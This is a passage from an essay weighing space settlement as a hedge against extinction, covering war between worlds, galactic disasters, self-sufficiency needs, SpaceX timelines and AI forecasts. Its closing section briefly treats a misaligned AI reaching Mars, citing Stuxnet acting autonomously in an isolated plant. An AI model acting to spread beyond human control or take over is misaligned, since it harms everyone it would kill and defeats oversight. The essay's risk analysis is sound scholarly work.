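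Rendall compares this with the difficulty of war between Europe and the Americas in earlier times, but distance did not always protect the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred men and, helped by local allies and smallpox, overthrew the Aztec empire within about two years. Distance protects a society that is roughly as strong as its attackers, and a young Martian town would be much weaker than Earth. Danaher's isolated neighbours are also a poor model for a town that still imports its microchips. While the settlers still depended on Earth, they would have the most to quarrel with it about, including debts, taxes and ownership of the air plant.

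Kovic argued in 2021 that settlement needs rules of its own, but he was unsure whether governments could agree on them "before it is too late" (quoted in Ćirković 2022, *The nutshell kings*). The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bans nuclear weapons from orbit and from other worlds, and it gives countries the right to visit each other's stations on those worlds if they offer the same access in return. But the treaty binds states on Earth, and a Martian government that had declared independence might not consider itself a party to it.

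Kovic also warns of "reactionary colonies", but Ćirković thinks it is arrogant to judge people centuries from now by today's politics. His objection is reasonable for matters of taste, but less convincing if a colony mistreats children who were born there and cannot leave. Ćirković accepts that an interplanetary war could involve realistic weapons, but replies that people already have weapons able to ruin their only planet, and that this danger will remain as long as they have only one.

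### Whether each planet would strike first

Forrest Landry, an independent writer, goes further than Torres and argues that if people settle Mars, one planet will certainly destroy the other within about a thousand years. In his account, communication delays make the two planets' cultures and technologies drift apart until neither side can keep track of the weapons the other might have. Each side knows that the other could destroy it without warning and that no defence is possible. He concludes that one side will eventually attack, because whichever strikes first survives.

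Critics of the argument note that messages between Britain and Australia once took months, yet Australians showed no desire to attack Britain. Landry replies that technology changed slowly then, and that modern societies have become more divided even though everyone gets the news at once. His point about technology is fair. But if people grow apart while sharing the same news, delay is probably not the main cause of division, and a planet 20 minutes away by radio may be no more likely to grow apart from us than a neighbouring country.

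Landry then assumes that each planet would lose track of the other's weapons. But students, migrants and weapons inspectors could travel between Earth and Mars, and each planet could watch the other through telescopes. Landry answers in the abstract that signals limited by the speed of light can never fully control fast-changing events on another planet. This is true, but peace has never required full control. For example, American inspectors did not know everything that happened in Soviet laboratories.

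The claimed lack of warning is also questionable. A warhead on an ordinary rocket would take months to reach Mars. On Earth, leaders may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, and false alarms have nearly caused launches several times. With months of warning, a government could investigate and prepare to retaliate. Landry's claim therefore depends on weapons that arrive quickly or unseen, such as beams, pathogens or hostile software.

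Even with such a weapon, striking first makes sense only under certain conditions. Let *d* be the chance that a surprise attack destroys the other side's ability to retaliate, and suppose the attacker dies if the attack fails. Let *a* be the chance that the other side will attack, successfully, if nobody attacks it first. Striking first then improves a planet's chance of survival only if:

1 − *d* < *a*

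If an attack has an 80 percent chance of disarming the enemy, a planet gains by striking only if it thinks the enemy is more than 20 percent likely to attack. Each side can make an attack on itself less tempting by hiding some weapons, as navies do with submarines, and the solar system has plenty of hiding places. Settlements on other worlds might also punish an aggressor, so a system with five inhabited worlds could be safer in this respect than one with two.

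Landry makes a stronger argument when he says that Earth and Mars would not share a common fate. A country that started a large nuclear war on Earth might starve in the nuclear winter that followed, even if nobody fired back. People on Mars could destroy every city on Earth without harming their own food supply, provided they no longer needed Earth's supplies. A settlement would therefore lose one of the reasons countries now have for restraint when it became self-sufficient, which is also when it would become useful as a hedge.

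None of this makes war certain. Even a 0.1 percent chance of war each year would add up to a 63 percent chance over a thousand years, but the same arithmetic applies to rival nuclear powers on Earth, whose missiles can reach each other's territory in half an hour.

### How likely the war would have to be

Critics of settlement rarely say how likely a war between worlds would have to be to outweigh the protection that a second world offers. That threshold depends partly on whom the war would kill. If it destroyed only the Martian town, the loss of life would be terrible, but humanity would be no closer to extinction than if nobody had gone. If it killed everyone on Earth but spared a self-sufficient Mars, settlement would have caused the worst disaster in history, but the species would survive. A war would cause extinction only if it killed everyone on both planets, or killed everyone on one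 and left the other unable to survive alone.

In the earlier calculation from Ord's figures, a second world cut the risk from 13.3 percent a century to 10.1 percent if quarantine always worked, but only to 13.0 percent if it never did. As a rough threshold, a war that ended both worlds would cancel the benefit if its chance were about 3.5 percent a century in the first case, or about 0.3 percent in the second.

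For comparison, Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war on Earth this century at 0.1 percent, although the countries involved have thousands of warheads and very little time to think. It is hard to see why a war across 55 million kilometres or more would be 35 times as likely to kill everyone. Three times as likely is easier to imagine, particularly if the weapon were a disease. So Deudney and Torres have a reasonable case if one expects little protection from a second world, and a weak one otherwise. Their case is stronger if they count suffering as well as extinction, because even a war with many survivors would then be a reason against settlement.

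### Disasters that could spread across a galaxy

Many of the dangers Torres fears are further off, among settlements around other stars, and include weapons able to destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling apart all the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. The destruction would also take tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the enemy time to prepare.

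He thinks war between stars would be rare even with ordinary weapons. Defenders would have far better information and supplies than a fleet that had travelled for decades, and they could wreck whatever the attackers had come for. Attackers who wanted resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars instead. Those who wanted to spread a faith or an ideology could do it more easily by radio. These are good reasons to expect few wars of plunder or conversion, but they have little bearing on an attack made out of fear, to remove a threat.

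The more serious worry is about disasters that can start small. In 2025 the researcher Jordan Stone listed dangers that might end a civilisation however many star systems it had settled. Unlike the effects of an eruption or a supernova, these dangers could spread any distance. Stone presented his percentages as guesses.

| Danger | Could it happen at all? | If it happened, could it end a galactic civilisation? |
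|---|---|---|
| Self-copying machines | 100% | 75% |
| Strange matter that converts ordinary matter | 20% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |
| Changes to the basic constants of physics | 10% | 100% |
| Contact with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Collapse of society or loss of its values | 10% | 100% |
| Superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
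| War with aliens | 75% | 90% |

Stone concluded that at least one of these dangers is extremely likely to be both possible and capable of ending everything. If his guesses were independent, they would imply a 99.6 percent chance of this. But in a 2026 sequel he put the same chance at 20 to 70 percent and said his estimate varied from day to day. The later figure probably better reflects what he believes, because multiplying ten rough guesses together can produce a near certainty that the person who made them does not believe.

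Several entries are also open to challenge. Stone based his 50 percent for vacuum decay on a survey of physicists, but one critic noted that the physicists had been asked whether space could decay at all, and were much less confident that anyone could make it decay. Stone answered that a sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics allow. The critic replied that physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could ever build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

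Self-copying machines are a more realistic danger, since they would need neither new physics nor a star's worth of energy. Somebody could build one probe that made copies of itself and destroyed any civilisation it found. An advanced society might detect and destroy such probes while they were few, but stopping them would be harder if they had first multiplied around empty stars. In 2025 Stone expected attackers to have the advantage in any conflict between star systems. By 2026 he thought basic physics favoured the defenders, though he did not know by how much. That change weakens his own case considerably, because the galaxy could survive a few madmen if defenders usually won.

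Stone's argument needs only one disaster of this kind, whichever it is, to be possible and impossible to defend against. The danger then depends on how many groups are able to start it. Ord calculated that if people settled 100 billion star systems, each century would carry as much of this risk as 100 billion centuries in a single system. To keep the total risk to 1 percent a century, each system would have to keep its own share to one in ten trillion.

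Ord notes, however, that doubling the number of people in a well-governed system might not double the danger, because its government can restrain its most reckless citizens. Nobody restrains independent governments, so doubling their number might double the danger.

Stone also argued that disaster becomes almost inevitable over a long enough time. This is correct if the risk stays the same or falls too slowly. But if the risk starts at 1 percent a century and halves every century, the total never exceeds 2 percent. Ord thinks long-term survival requires a steady reduction of this kind. New settlements would add to the risk, and billions of them within a few centuries could easily outweigh the reduction.

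### When another world makes things worse

The simple survival formula treated the risk of a shared disaster as fixed, however many worlds people had settled. Ord's remark suggests that it should grow with their number. Suppose that in some period each world has a chance *p* of losing its people to a local disaster, and a chance *s* of starting a disaster that ends every world. Humanity survives if nobody starts the universal disaster and at least one world escapes the local ones. With *n* worlds:

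chance of losing everyone = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ(1 − *p*ⁿ)

The table uses 10 percent for *p* and 0.1 percent for *s*, both invented for illustration.

| Worlds | Every world suffers a local disaster | Some world starts a universal disaster | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.41% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
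| 100 | almost 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 63% | 63% |

Settling a second world cuts the risk of extinction by nearly nine percentage points, and a third removes most of the remaining risk. A fourth increases the risk slightly, and with 107 worlds it is higher than with one.

Going from *n* worlds to *n* + 1 lowers the local risk by *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*) and raises the risk of a universal disaster by about *s*. As a rough rule, then, another world lowers the total risk only while *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*) is greater than *s*. If *s* were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the safest number of worlds would only double, to six, because a few backups already remove nearly all the local risk. It would then take about 100,000 worlds to bring the total risk back to its starting level.

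The formula unrealistically treats every world as equally dangerous. A farming town with one small laboratory could not start most of the disasters on Stone's list, while a civilisation that used all of its star's energy might be able to start several. The formula also assumes that survivors resettle any lost worlds before the next period begins. Still, the pattern does not depend much on these details. Unless universal disasters are nearly as likely as local ones, the first extra world or two make people safer, so Stone's argument is a poor reason to stay away from Mars, though a much better reason not to settle the whole galaxy.

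Settlement may be difficult to stop partway. Stone fears that the first ship to another star could begin an irreversible expansion, and in 2025 he wanted a ban on such voyages until people had worked out how to govern the result. There is probably time to do so, since he reported that the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, put the first interstellar mission in 2248. He also acknowledged that people on faster ships, launched later, might overtake the first settlers and persuade them to accept common rules.

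### Keeping many worlds safe

In his 2026 sequel, Stone looked for ways to settle the stars without multiplying the danger. He reasoned that the danger comes from many powerful groups making their own decisions, so it would shrink if the groups were weaker, more alike or fewer.

Limiting each civilisation's power would help if the worst disasters need a great deal of energy. If causing vacuum decay took the output of ten stars, for example, no civilisation limited to one could do it. But whoever enforced the limit would need more power than everyone else, and so would be the one group able to cause the disaster. Stone also worries about the enforcer's effect on freedom. Neighbours could instead act together against anyone who breaks the rule, but they could also pool their resources to exceed the limit. He discusses a less intrusive plan, in which monitors built into every settlement would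 look only for a few forbidden projects and raise the alarm. None of these limits would do much about self-copying machines, because they start small.

A second hope is that advanced civilisations will come to hold the same values. They would only have to agree to leave certain experiments alone, and Stone considers this hope one of the best reasons not to be too alarmed. But 100 billion civilisations would have to agree almost without exception. They could make agreement more likely by putting copies of one AI system in charge everywhere, but a flaw in that system would then put them all at risk.

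People could also reduce the number of independent groups. Robots might collect energy from distant stars while everybody lived in one place, or people might live in simulated worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. Both plans would give up some of the protection that spreading out was meant to provide. Under the first, for example, there would be no humans elsewhere to survive a disaster that killed everybody in that one place. If there are aliens, people do not control how many powerful groups exist.

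Harry (2026) takes the same worry furthest in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* and recommends staying on Earth. Settlers around another star would be too far away for ordinary conversation and would have no obligation to stay in touch. Over millions of years their beliefs and technology might change beyond recognition, and their descendants could return to take Earth by force. Harry considers this a greater danger than any astronomical threat, because astronomers can predict stellar explosions and close encounters but nobody can predict how a civilisation will change. If people have to leave, he thinks they should all go together.

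Harry's conclusion doesn't follow, because a danger can be hard to predict and still be very unlikely, and he does not estimate the chance of such an attack. He also compares it only with natural events. The largest risks in Ord's estimates come from people and their inventions, and those risks are no easier to predict on one world than on two.

Staying on Earth would also bring risks. Harry proposes shading Earth from the ageing Sun and lighting it with energy from fusion reactors floating in the atmospheres of the giant planets. He calculates that this could keep Earth habitable for 9.1 quadrillion years. He hopes that depending on one system would hold society together, and that knowing they would die too would deter saboteurs. But he acknowledges that if the shade failed, all life on Earth could die within hours. He would keep a temporary shade folded on the Moon, ready to cover Earth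 for a month while a replacement for the main one moved into place.

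## Whether a settlement could live without Earth, and how soon

Harry fears that settlers' descendants might come back to conquer Earth, while Musk hopes that they might come back to rescue it. Both imagine people who no longer need Earth. Musk told the Mars Society in 2020 that "the acid test" is whether Mars dies out if the ships from Earth stop coming, as the journalist Mike Brown reported in Inverse's *SpaceX Mars city*. Musk said the cause could be nuclear war or something banal. A bankruptcy or a change of government could also stop the ships. A settlement that fails this test adds little protection against extinction, so much of the dispute depends on what a settlement would need to pass it and how long that would take.

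A settlement on Earth has failed after losing outside supplies. Polynesians lived for centuries on Henderson, a small coral island in the South Pacific, and brought in stone for their tools from other islands. When the trade ended in about 1450, they made tools from clam shells instead. They also had breathable air, rain and plenty of fish, but nobody was left when a Spanish expedition arrived in 1606.

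### Air, water and power

Engineers have made the most progress with air and water. Between 2021 and 2023, a device aboard the Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours. Equipment on the International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of the crew's water. A system that loses 2 percent of its water each cycle loses about half after 34 cycles, so settlers would also have to mine ice. NASA's Phoenix lander scraped up some ice on Mars in 2008, but nobody has yet mined and purified any. On the Moon, the ice lies mainly in polar craters that sunlight never reaches, and nobody knows how much there is.

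All of these machines came from Earth. To live without Earth, settlers would have to make the machines as well as the oxygen, and nobody has shown how a small town could do that.

Sunlight on Mars is less than half as strong as on Earth, and in 2018 a planet-wide dust storm permanently disabled the solar-powered rover Opportunity. A nuclear reactor would keep running through a storm. American engineers ran a small prototype for 28 hours in Nevada in 2018, but nobody has operated one on another world. Settlers would eventually have to make new solar panels or reactor fuel themselves, and so far engineers have only outlined how they could do this.

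### Food

The planetary scientist Kevin Cannon thinks food is probably the hardest thing to make locally, according to *How to Feed a Mars Colony of 1 Million People*. His publisher, Mary Ann Liebert (2019), reports that he and Daniel Britt modelled a Martian population growing to a million and concluded that it could feed itself within 100 years. In their model, about 6,900 ships bring a million immigrants over the century, and settlers have about 340,000 children. They eat wheat, maize, sweet potatoes, crickets and laboratory-grown chicken. The farms fill about 14,500 kilometres of tunnels, each 3.6 metres wide.

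That is about 52 square metres of tunnel per person. If lamps lit the whole area and drew an average of 100 watts per square metre, growing each person's food would take about 5 kilowatts of continuous power, more than three times the total US electricity supply per person. Settlers would also have to dig about 145 kilometres of tunnel a year. Swiss engineers took about 17 years to dig a similar length of much wider tunnel for the Gotthard railway. Cannon and Britt's study gives a good idea of how much farming a large settlement would need, but does not show that settlers could build the farms or keep them running without imports.

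The best-known practical test went badly. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a huge greenhouse in Arizona, for two years. They each had about 250 square metres of farmland, nearly five times the space in Cannon and Britt's tunnels. They grew more than 80 percent of their food but were often hungry. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen, which fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent after 16 months, and the managers had to pump more in. Later experiments have done better with smaller crews and simpler systems. But Arguello, Hammer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling*, say there is still no method for producing food sustainably in low gravity.

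### Medicine, spare parts and computer chips

Researchers at Duke University found in 2024 that more than half of the medicines stocked on the International Space Station expire within three years. A Martian town could import fresh supplies at each launch window. Without Earth, it would have to make its own drugs, starting with the solvents and other basic chemicals that factories on Earth buy from one another. Some patients also need care that no small hospital can give. In January 2026 NASA brought four astronauts home early because one had a medical problem, and it could not have done this if they had been on Mars.

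Spare parts are a bigger burden than food in some plans. In 2014 Sydney Do and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied a Dutch company's proposal to send four settlers to Mars every 26 months. They found that by the eleventh year spare parts would make up 62 percent of the mass of deliveries, because each new group would add machines that wear out. Astronauts have printed plastic tools in orbit since 2014 and metal parts since 2024, using material from Earth.

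In *How To Industrialize Mars*, the engineer and self-described enthusiast Casey Handmer (2018) counts a town as independent only if it can rebuild every part of itself from local materials at least as fast as the parts break. He thinks the space station or an Antarctic base would last about a year alone, and some nuclear submarines perhaps five. An independent Martian city would have to make its own computers and rockets, which he calls daunting even for large, wealthy countries.

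Advanced computer chips would be extremely hard to make without Earth's industry. The machines that produce them have more than 100,000 parts, and a single Dutch company assembles them from the products of thousands of suppliers. Settlers could manage with much cruder chips. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, a young American, made a chip in his family's garage with 1,200 transistors, which was roughly the standard of the early 1970s. But he used second-hand equipment from the chip industry, and he could buy pure silicon and chemicals. Chips weigh little and can last for decades, so they are easy to stockpile, and a settlement might run short of pumps and seals long before it ran short of computers.

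### Children

No mammal has conceived and given birth in space. In an experiment published in 2023, Japanese researchers grew mouse embryos on the International Space Station for four days, and most of the survivors looked normal. In 1983 Soviet scientists flew pregnant rats, which gave birth after returning to Earth. These results are encouraging, but they cover only short stages of pregnancy in weightlessness and are little help in predicting how a whole pregnancy, or a childhood, would go in Martian gravity.

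The only people who have lived in partial gravity are the 12 Apollo astronauts who walked on the Moon, and none stayed much longer than three days. Nobody knows whether a girl who grew up on Mars would have bones strong enough for pregnancy and childbirth. If not, settlers might have to raise families in rotating habitats that imitate Earth's gravity. The problem would probably be worse on the Moon, where gravity is less than half as strong as on Mars.

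In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith treat reproduction as one of the main reasons not to rush space settlement. They began as enthusiasts but came to think that advocates had talked about rockets but neglected reproduction, ecosystems and law. They recommend decades of research before sending a large number of people at once. They also argue that a damaged Earth would still be a better home than Mars. Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, likewise says that Earth would be easier to live on even after total nuclear war.

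That comparison is fair, but a hedge only has to keep some people alive, however uncomfortably, when everyone on Earth is dead. The Weinersmiths' point about research is harder to answer. Scientists could raise several generations of mice in a rotating laboratory in Earth orbit for a tiny fraction of the cost of a town, and a bad result would change the whole plan.

### Why one study says 22 people and another a million

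Published estimates of the smallest workable settlement differ more than ten-thousandfold, mainly because researchers are measuring different things.

| Estimate | People | What the number is meant to secure | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguello and colleagues | 22 | at least ten people alive for 28 years | food and newcomers arrive from Earth |
| Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi | 98 | a healthy gene pool on a long voyage | rules on who has children with whom |
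| Jean-Marc Salotti | 110 | enough working hours to survive | a simple way of life without computers |
| Cameron Smith | 14,000 to 44,000 | genetic diversity, even after a disaster | no strict control of partners |
| Musk and Handmer | a million or more | a complete industrial economy | rapid growth over decades |

The lowest figure, 22 people, comes from a simulation in which settlers work, meet, suffer accidents and sometimes die. Ships bring food every 78 weeks, which is more often than launch windows to Mars would allow, and sometimes bring four new people. Arguello and colleagues ran each starting size five times and called a colony stable if its population stayed at ten or more, apart from short dips. Colonies that started with 22 people met this standard, but those that started with 26 or 38 did not, so luck clearly affected the results. The simulation models how personalities cope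 with stress. It cannot test whether a colony could live without Earth, because the ships never stop permanently.

Salotti, a French engineer, did try to model independence. His 2020 calculation compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours that settlers have. Many tasks take less time per person in a larger group because people share the results. If someone living alone would need *r* hours a year for a task, each member of a group of *n* people needs:

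hours per person = *r* / *n*ᵃ

The exponent *a* is near 0 for tasks that people can hardly share, such as picking fruit, and closer to 1 for tasks they can share easily. Salotti uses 0.7 for making oxygen, so a group of 100 cuts each person's time to about one twenty-fifth. For building homes, he suggests 0.3, which cuts it to only about a quarter. He adds up the time needed for farming, energy, industry, building and social life, and finds that 110 people is the smallest group with enough time for all of it.

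He calls this a rough estimate, and it is very sensitive to his guesses. If *a* averaged 0.5 and the work took twice as long as he thinks, the minimum would rise fourfold, to 440. He also seems to have undercounted working time. He allows ten hours a day for sleep, meals and washing, which leaves fourteen, but he bases his figure for working time on ten. Correcting this would lower the minimum.

The way of life he assumes affects the result much more. His settlers share one dome and grow food in glass greenhouses without electric lamps. They make solar panels and spacesuits without computers or robots, which he admits would be difficult, and they may accept living three to five years less in exchange for windows instead of thick radiation shielding. They also start with a working base. If all that is possible, a small group could survive and spend centuries developing a modern society. But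 110 people would include perhaps one doctor and one person who understood solar panels well, and a single accident could kill both.

The million-person figure reflects the range of industries a settlement would need. Musk wrote in a 2017 paper that a self-sustaining city would need at least that many people, according to Fortune (2017), and Handmer reached a similar number by considering the labour needed to make everything locally. Even a million may be too few. Handmer notes that Cuba, with 11 million people and a mild climate, imports or recycles practically all its advanced industrial products. This doesn't prove that Cubans couldn't make everything themselves, since they don't have to, but a million people who also had to manufacture their air would need to be far more productive than the population of any country today.

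The threshold for insurance against extinction probably lies between Salotti's and Handmer's. Survivors would need to replace every pump before it fails, but they could stay alive without rockets or good computers. Nobody has worked out in detail the shortest list of industries that would make this possible. Such a list would be more useful than another population estimate.

### A settlement that could last ten years

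A settlement that fails Musk's test could still save humanity if it lasted ten years and then sent people back to Earth. Most of the soot from a nuclear war would have cleared by then, and a pathogen that killed everyone on Earth might have died out for lack of hosts. The returning settlers would find breathable air, farmland and a large supply of abandoned tools. But they could not return if mirror bacteria had spread through the soil or a misaligned AI still controlled the planet.

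This is a much easier goal than full independence. A few hundred people could meet it without a chip factory and without having children on Mars, but they would mainly need large stores. Suppose a town depends on a hundred kinds of machine, and each kind fails on average twice in ten years. To be 99 percent sure of not running out of any kind in that time, the town would need about nine spares of each rather than two, because some kinds would fail more often than average.

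Getting home from Mars would be hard. Settlers would have to make hundreds of tonnes of fuel and liquid oxygen for a returning Starship. SpaceX also designs the ship to land between the arms of a launch tower, and nobody on Earth would be maintaining the tower. From the Moon, people could return in three days in a capsule with parachutes. The Moon is therefore the better site for a refuge of this kind, although a shelter on Earth would serve much the same purpose for far less money.

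A partly independent settlement also puts its own people at risk. Handmer expects "a dangerous decade or three" when a Martian city would be too small to survive alone and too large to evacuate. If supplies stopped during those years, everyone there might die, even if people on Earth were safe.

### SpaceX's dates and the rockets in late 2026

Musk claims that full independence could come much sooner than most engineers expect. In February 2026, when SpaceX moved its priority from Mars to the Moon, he said it could build a "self-growing" lunar city in less than 10 years, whereas a Martian one would take more than 20 (TRT World, *SpaceX prioritises 'self-growing city' on the Moon in less than 10 years*). He argued that engineers learn faster when they can fly more often. With a launch every ten days, they could fly to the Moon about 365 times in ten years, compared with four or five times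 to Mars. SpaceX still intends to start on a Martian city in five to seven years (Gamereactor, *Everything you need to know about Musk's plan*). In July Musk said he hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years, though he conceded that this was an outrageous number when only a dozen or so had ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*).

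His reason for going to the Moon first makes engineering sense. A pump that fails there can reach an engineer on Earth within days, and the Los Angeles Times article *What SpaceX and its record IPO have riding on the new race* (2026) notes that a lunar outpost would solve some of the same problems as a Martian one at less cost and risk. But the Moon is a worse place to become independent. It has hardly any carbon or nitrogen, which crops need, and its nights last two weeks, so greenhouses might need lamps. Salotti says 110 people could therefore be too few there, but that the question needs more detailed study. Frequent deliveries also remove the pressure to make things locally, so a city could grow quickly and still depend completely on imports, as many mining towns have done.

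SpaceX's plans for making money on the Moon may not help a settlement live without Earth either. The company's share prospectus describes lunar factories for large AI satellites, according to NDTV Profit's *SpaceX IPO Opens Tomorrow*. Those factories would serve customers on Earth, and satellites would not keep settlers alive if those customers disappeared. SpaceX is also more cautious with investors than Musk is in public, and its filing says that its lunar and interplanetary projects "may not achieve commercial viability" (quoted in Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*). Musk does have a personal reason to persist. KSAT's *A look at the SpaceX IPO by the numbers* (2026) reports that he receives part of his pay only if at least a million people live on Mars.

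Musk's earlier dates have mostly slipped. In 2017 he hoped that flights to Mars could begin as soon as 2023 and said a self-sustaining civilisation there would take 40 to 100 years, with about 100 people on each ship (Fortune). Moving a million people would then take 10,000 passenger flights, or more than 200 at every launch window for a century, plus cargo flights. SpaceX launched its smaller Falcon rockets about 165 times in 2025, so high launch rates are possible. Starship had made 15 test flights by November 2026, but none had gone to the Moon or Mars.

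SpaceX made progress on its latest flight. On 14 November it caught a Starship upper stage returning from orbit for the first time, after 22 hours in space, according to *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (Greenwood, 2026). The day before, the booster's engines had stopped too early, and it exploded after aborting its landing. SpaceX has yet to master refuelling in orbit, which a Starship needs to go to the Moon. Nobody knows how many refuelling flights a single Moon landing will take, according to *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026).

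The target in an October schedule for the lunar Starship's first landing is the end of 2027, which depends on those tests (*SpaceX готовит высадку на Луну уже в 2027 году* (2026)). NASA plans the Artemis III docking test for 2027 but has not set a firm date (Wall (2026), *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*). Two astronauts could land on the Moon as soon as 2028, in either a Starship or Blue Origin's Blue Moon, as a first step towards a base near its south pole (WTOP News, *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026)). As of October, NASA had not chosen between the two landers (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026)).

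China aims to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030. It tested its lander, Lanyue, on Earth in August 2025, and it plans to build a research station with Russia by about 2035. Both countries are planning bases with small crews. To be self-sufficient by 2036, a lunar city might have to be built within eight years of the first landing.

### Settlement dates and AI forecasts

Garrett argued that AI is advancing faster than settlement, and forecasts from 2026 mostly support this claim. The table shows when a Martian settlement might become self-sufficient if its first hundred people arrived in 2035, an illustrative and probably optimistic date.

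| Basis for the estimate | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Handmer's growth rate, up to a million people | about 29 years | 2064 |
| Musk's range from 2017 | 40 to 100 years | 2075 to 2135 |
| Cannon and Britt's model, food only | up to 100 years | by 2135 |
| Robert Zubrin, founder of the Mars Society | many centuries | after 2300 |

Handmer's own figure is about 40 years, but a population that starts at 100 and doubles every 26 months reaches a million in about 29. Both figures require the population and output per person to keep growing without a serious setback.

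Forecasters disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in April 2026 that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. In July, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May using a demanding standard, AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts thought such AI was 80 percent likely to arrive before 2100, and their median date, assuming it does, was 2050. The institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

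If the Metaculus date is right, general AI will arrive when there are at most a few people on the Moon and probably none on Mars. Superintelligence could come later, but it would have to come more than thirty years later for even Handmer's settlement to be ready. Someone who expects AI to develop this quickly has little reason to count on settlement to protect against the first dangerous systems, and money spent on rockets for that purpose would do more good in AI safety research.

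A settlement has a better chance of being ready before general AI arrives under the slower forecast, though still not a good one. A town that began in 2035 and grew at Handmer's rate would have about 12,000 people by 2050, far short of a million. But the experts' answers together imply roughly a 60 percent chance that general AI will not have arrived by 2050, and a 20 percent chance that it will not have arrived by 2100. So the settlement would have a 20 to 60 percent chance of being ready first on Handmer's schedule, and at most a 20 percent chance on the century-long schedules.

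AI could also shorten these schedules by supplying labour, the scarcest resource in both Salotti's and Handmer's accounts. Musk wants Tesla's humanoid robots, called Optimus, to help build on the Moon. In September he predicted that industry on the Moon and Mars would grow even faster than doubling every year, according to Rochefort's *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles* (2026). Doubling every year would multiply output about a thousandfold in a decade, but neither world has any industry to start from yet. A NASA-sponsored study had already sketched a robotic lunar factory in 1980 that would copy itself from local materials, but nobody has built one, even on Earth.

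If robots only made each settler ten times as productive, 100,000 people might do the work of a million. At Handmer's rate, the town would reach 100,000 people in about 22 years, compared with 29 years for a million, so the robots would save only about seven years. Robots would also make the town harder to sustain without Earth, because they need motors, batteries and chips, which Salotti's settlers manage without.

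AI could greatly shorten the wait if it could run mines and factories with hardly any people. But an AI that capable would have to exist before the settlement it built, so the settlement could not protect anyone if that AI turned out to be misaligned. The settlement might protect people from later disasters, as long as the machines running its air supply were safe.

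## Whether a hostile AI would stop at one planet

Even if a settlement became self-sufficient before anyone built a dangerous AI, it would protect people from that AI only if the AI did not reach beyond Earth. Ord doubts that limit would hold. In a passage from *The Precipice* that Rendall quotes in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, he calls the risk from misaligned AI "almost completely correlated" across planets, meaning that if it strikes one world it will probably strike them all. Musk is more hopeful. *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии* reports that he said in posts of July 2026 that people could potentially prevent an AI attack or a deadly computer virus, even one moving at the speed of light, from harming Mars because the planet is about 4 to 20 light-minutes away.

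Musk first encountered the problem in 2012, when he showed his rocket factory to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Musk said that a Mars colony might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. According to the biographer Walter Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work. Isaacson does not say whether AI would threaten Mars too. In the New York Times version, which Gizmodo Australia quotes, Hassabis said the plan would work "so long as super-intelligent machines didn't follow" people there.

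Ord's word "almost" means a settlement could still be useful. He puts the existential risk from AI at 10 percent this century. If an AI that killed everyone on Earth had a 95 percent chance of also killing the settlers, a self-sufficient settlement would still remove about half a percentage point of risk. That is more than the combined risk Ord gives to nuclear war, asteroids and the other mainly local hazards. If the settlers had an even chance of surviving, the settlement would remove five percentage points. The value of the hedge therefore depends heavily on how an AI could reach another world and whether it would try.

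### What a delay of minutes can stop

Musk is right to the extent that the distance to Mars would slow an attack from Earth. Nobody on Earth can steer a machine on Mars in real time, because a command and its reply take between 6 and 44 minutes. Someone breaking into an unfamiliar computer network usually tries something, looks at the result and chooses the next step. An attacker on Earth could do this on a Martian network between about 33 and 240 times a day. An intrusion that needed a thousand such steps would take between four days and a month, and the settlers might notice it in that time.

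A program that can choose its own next step does not need to wait for instructions from Earth. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, did its damage inside a plant with no internet connection. Its makers could not watch or guide it there, so they had built the whole plan into the program. A capable AI system could also improvise, and a copy running on Mars could interact with the settlers' machines without the signal delay from Earth.

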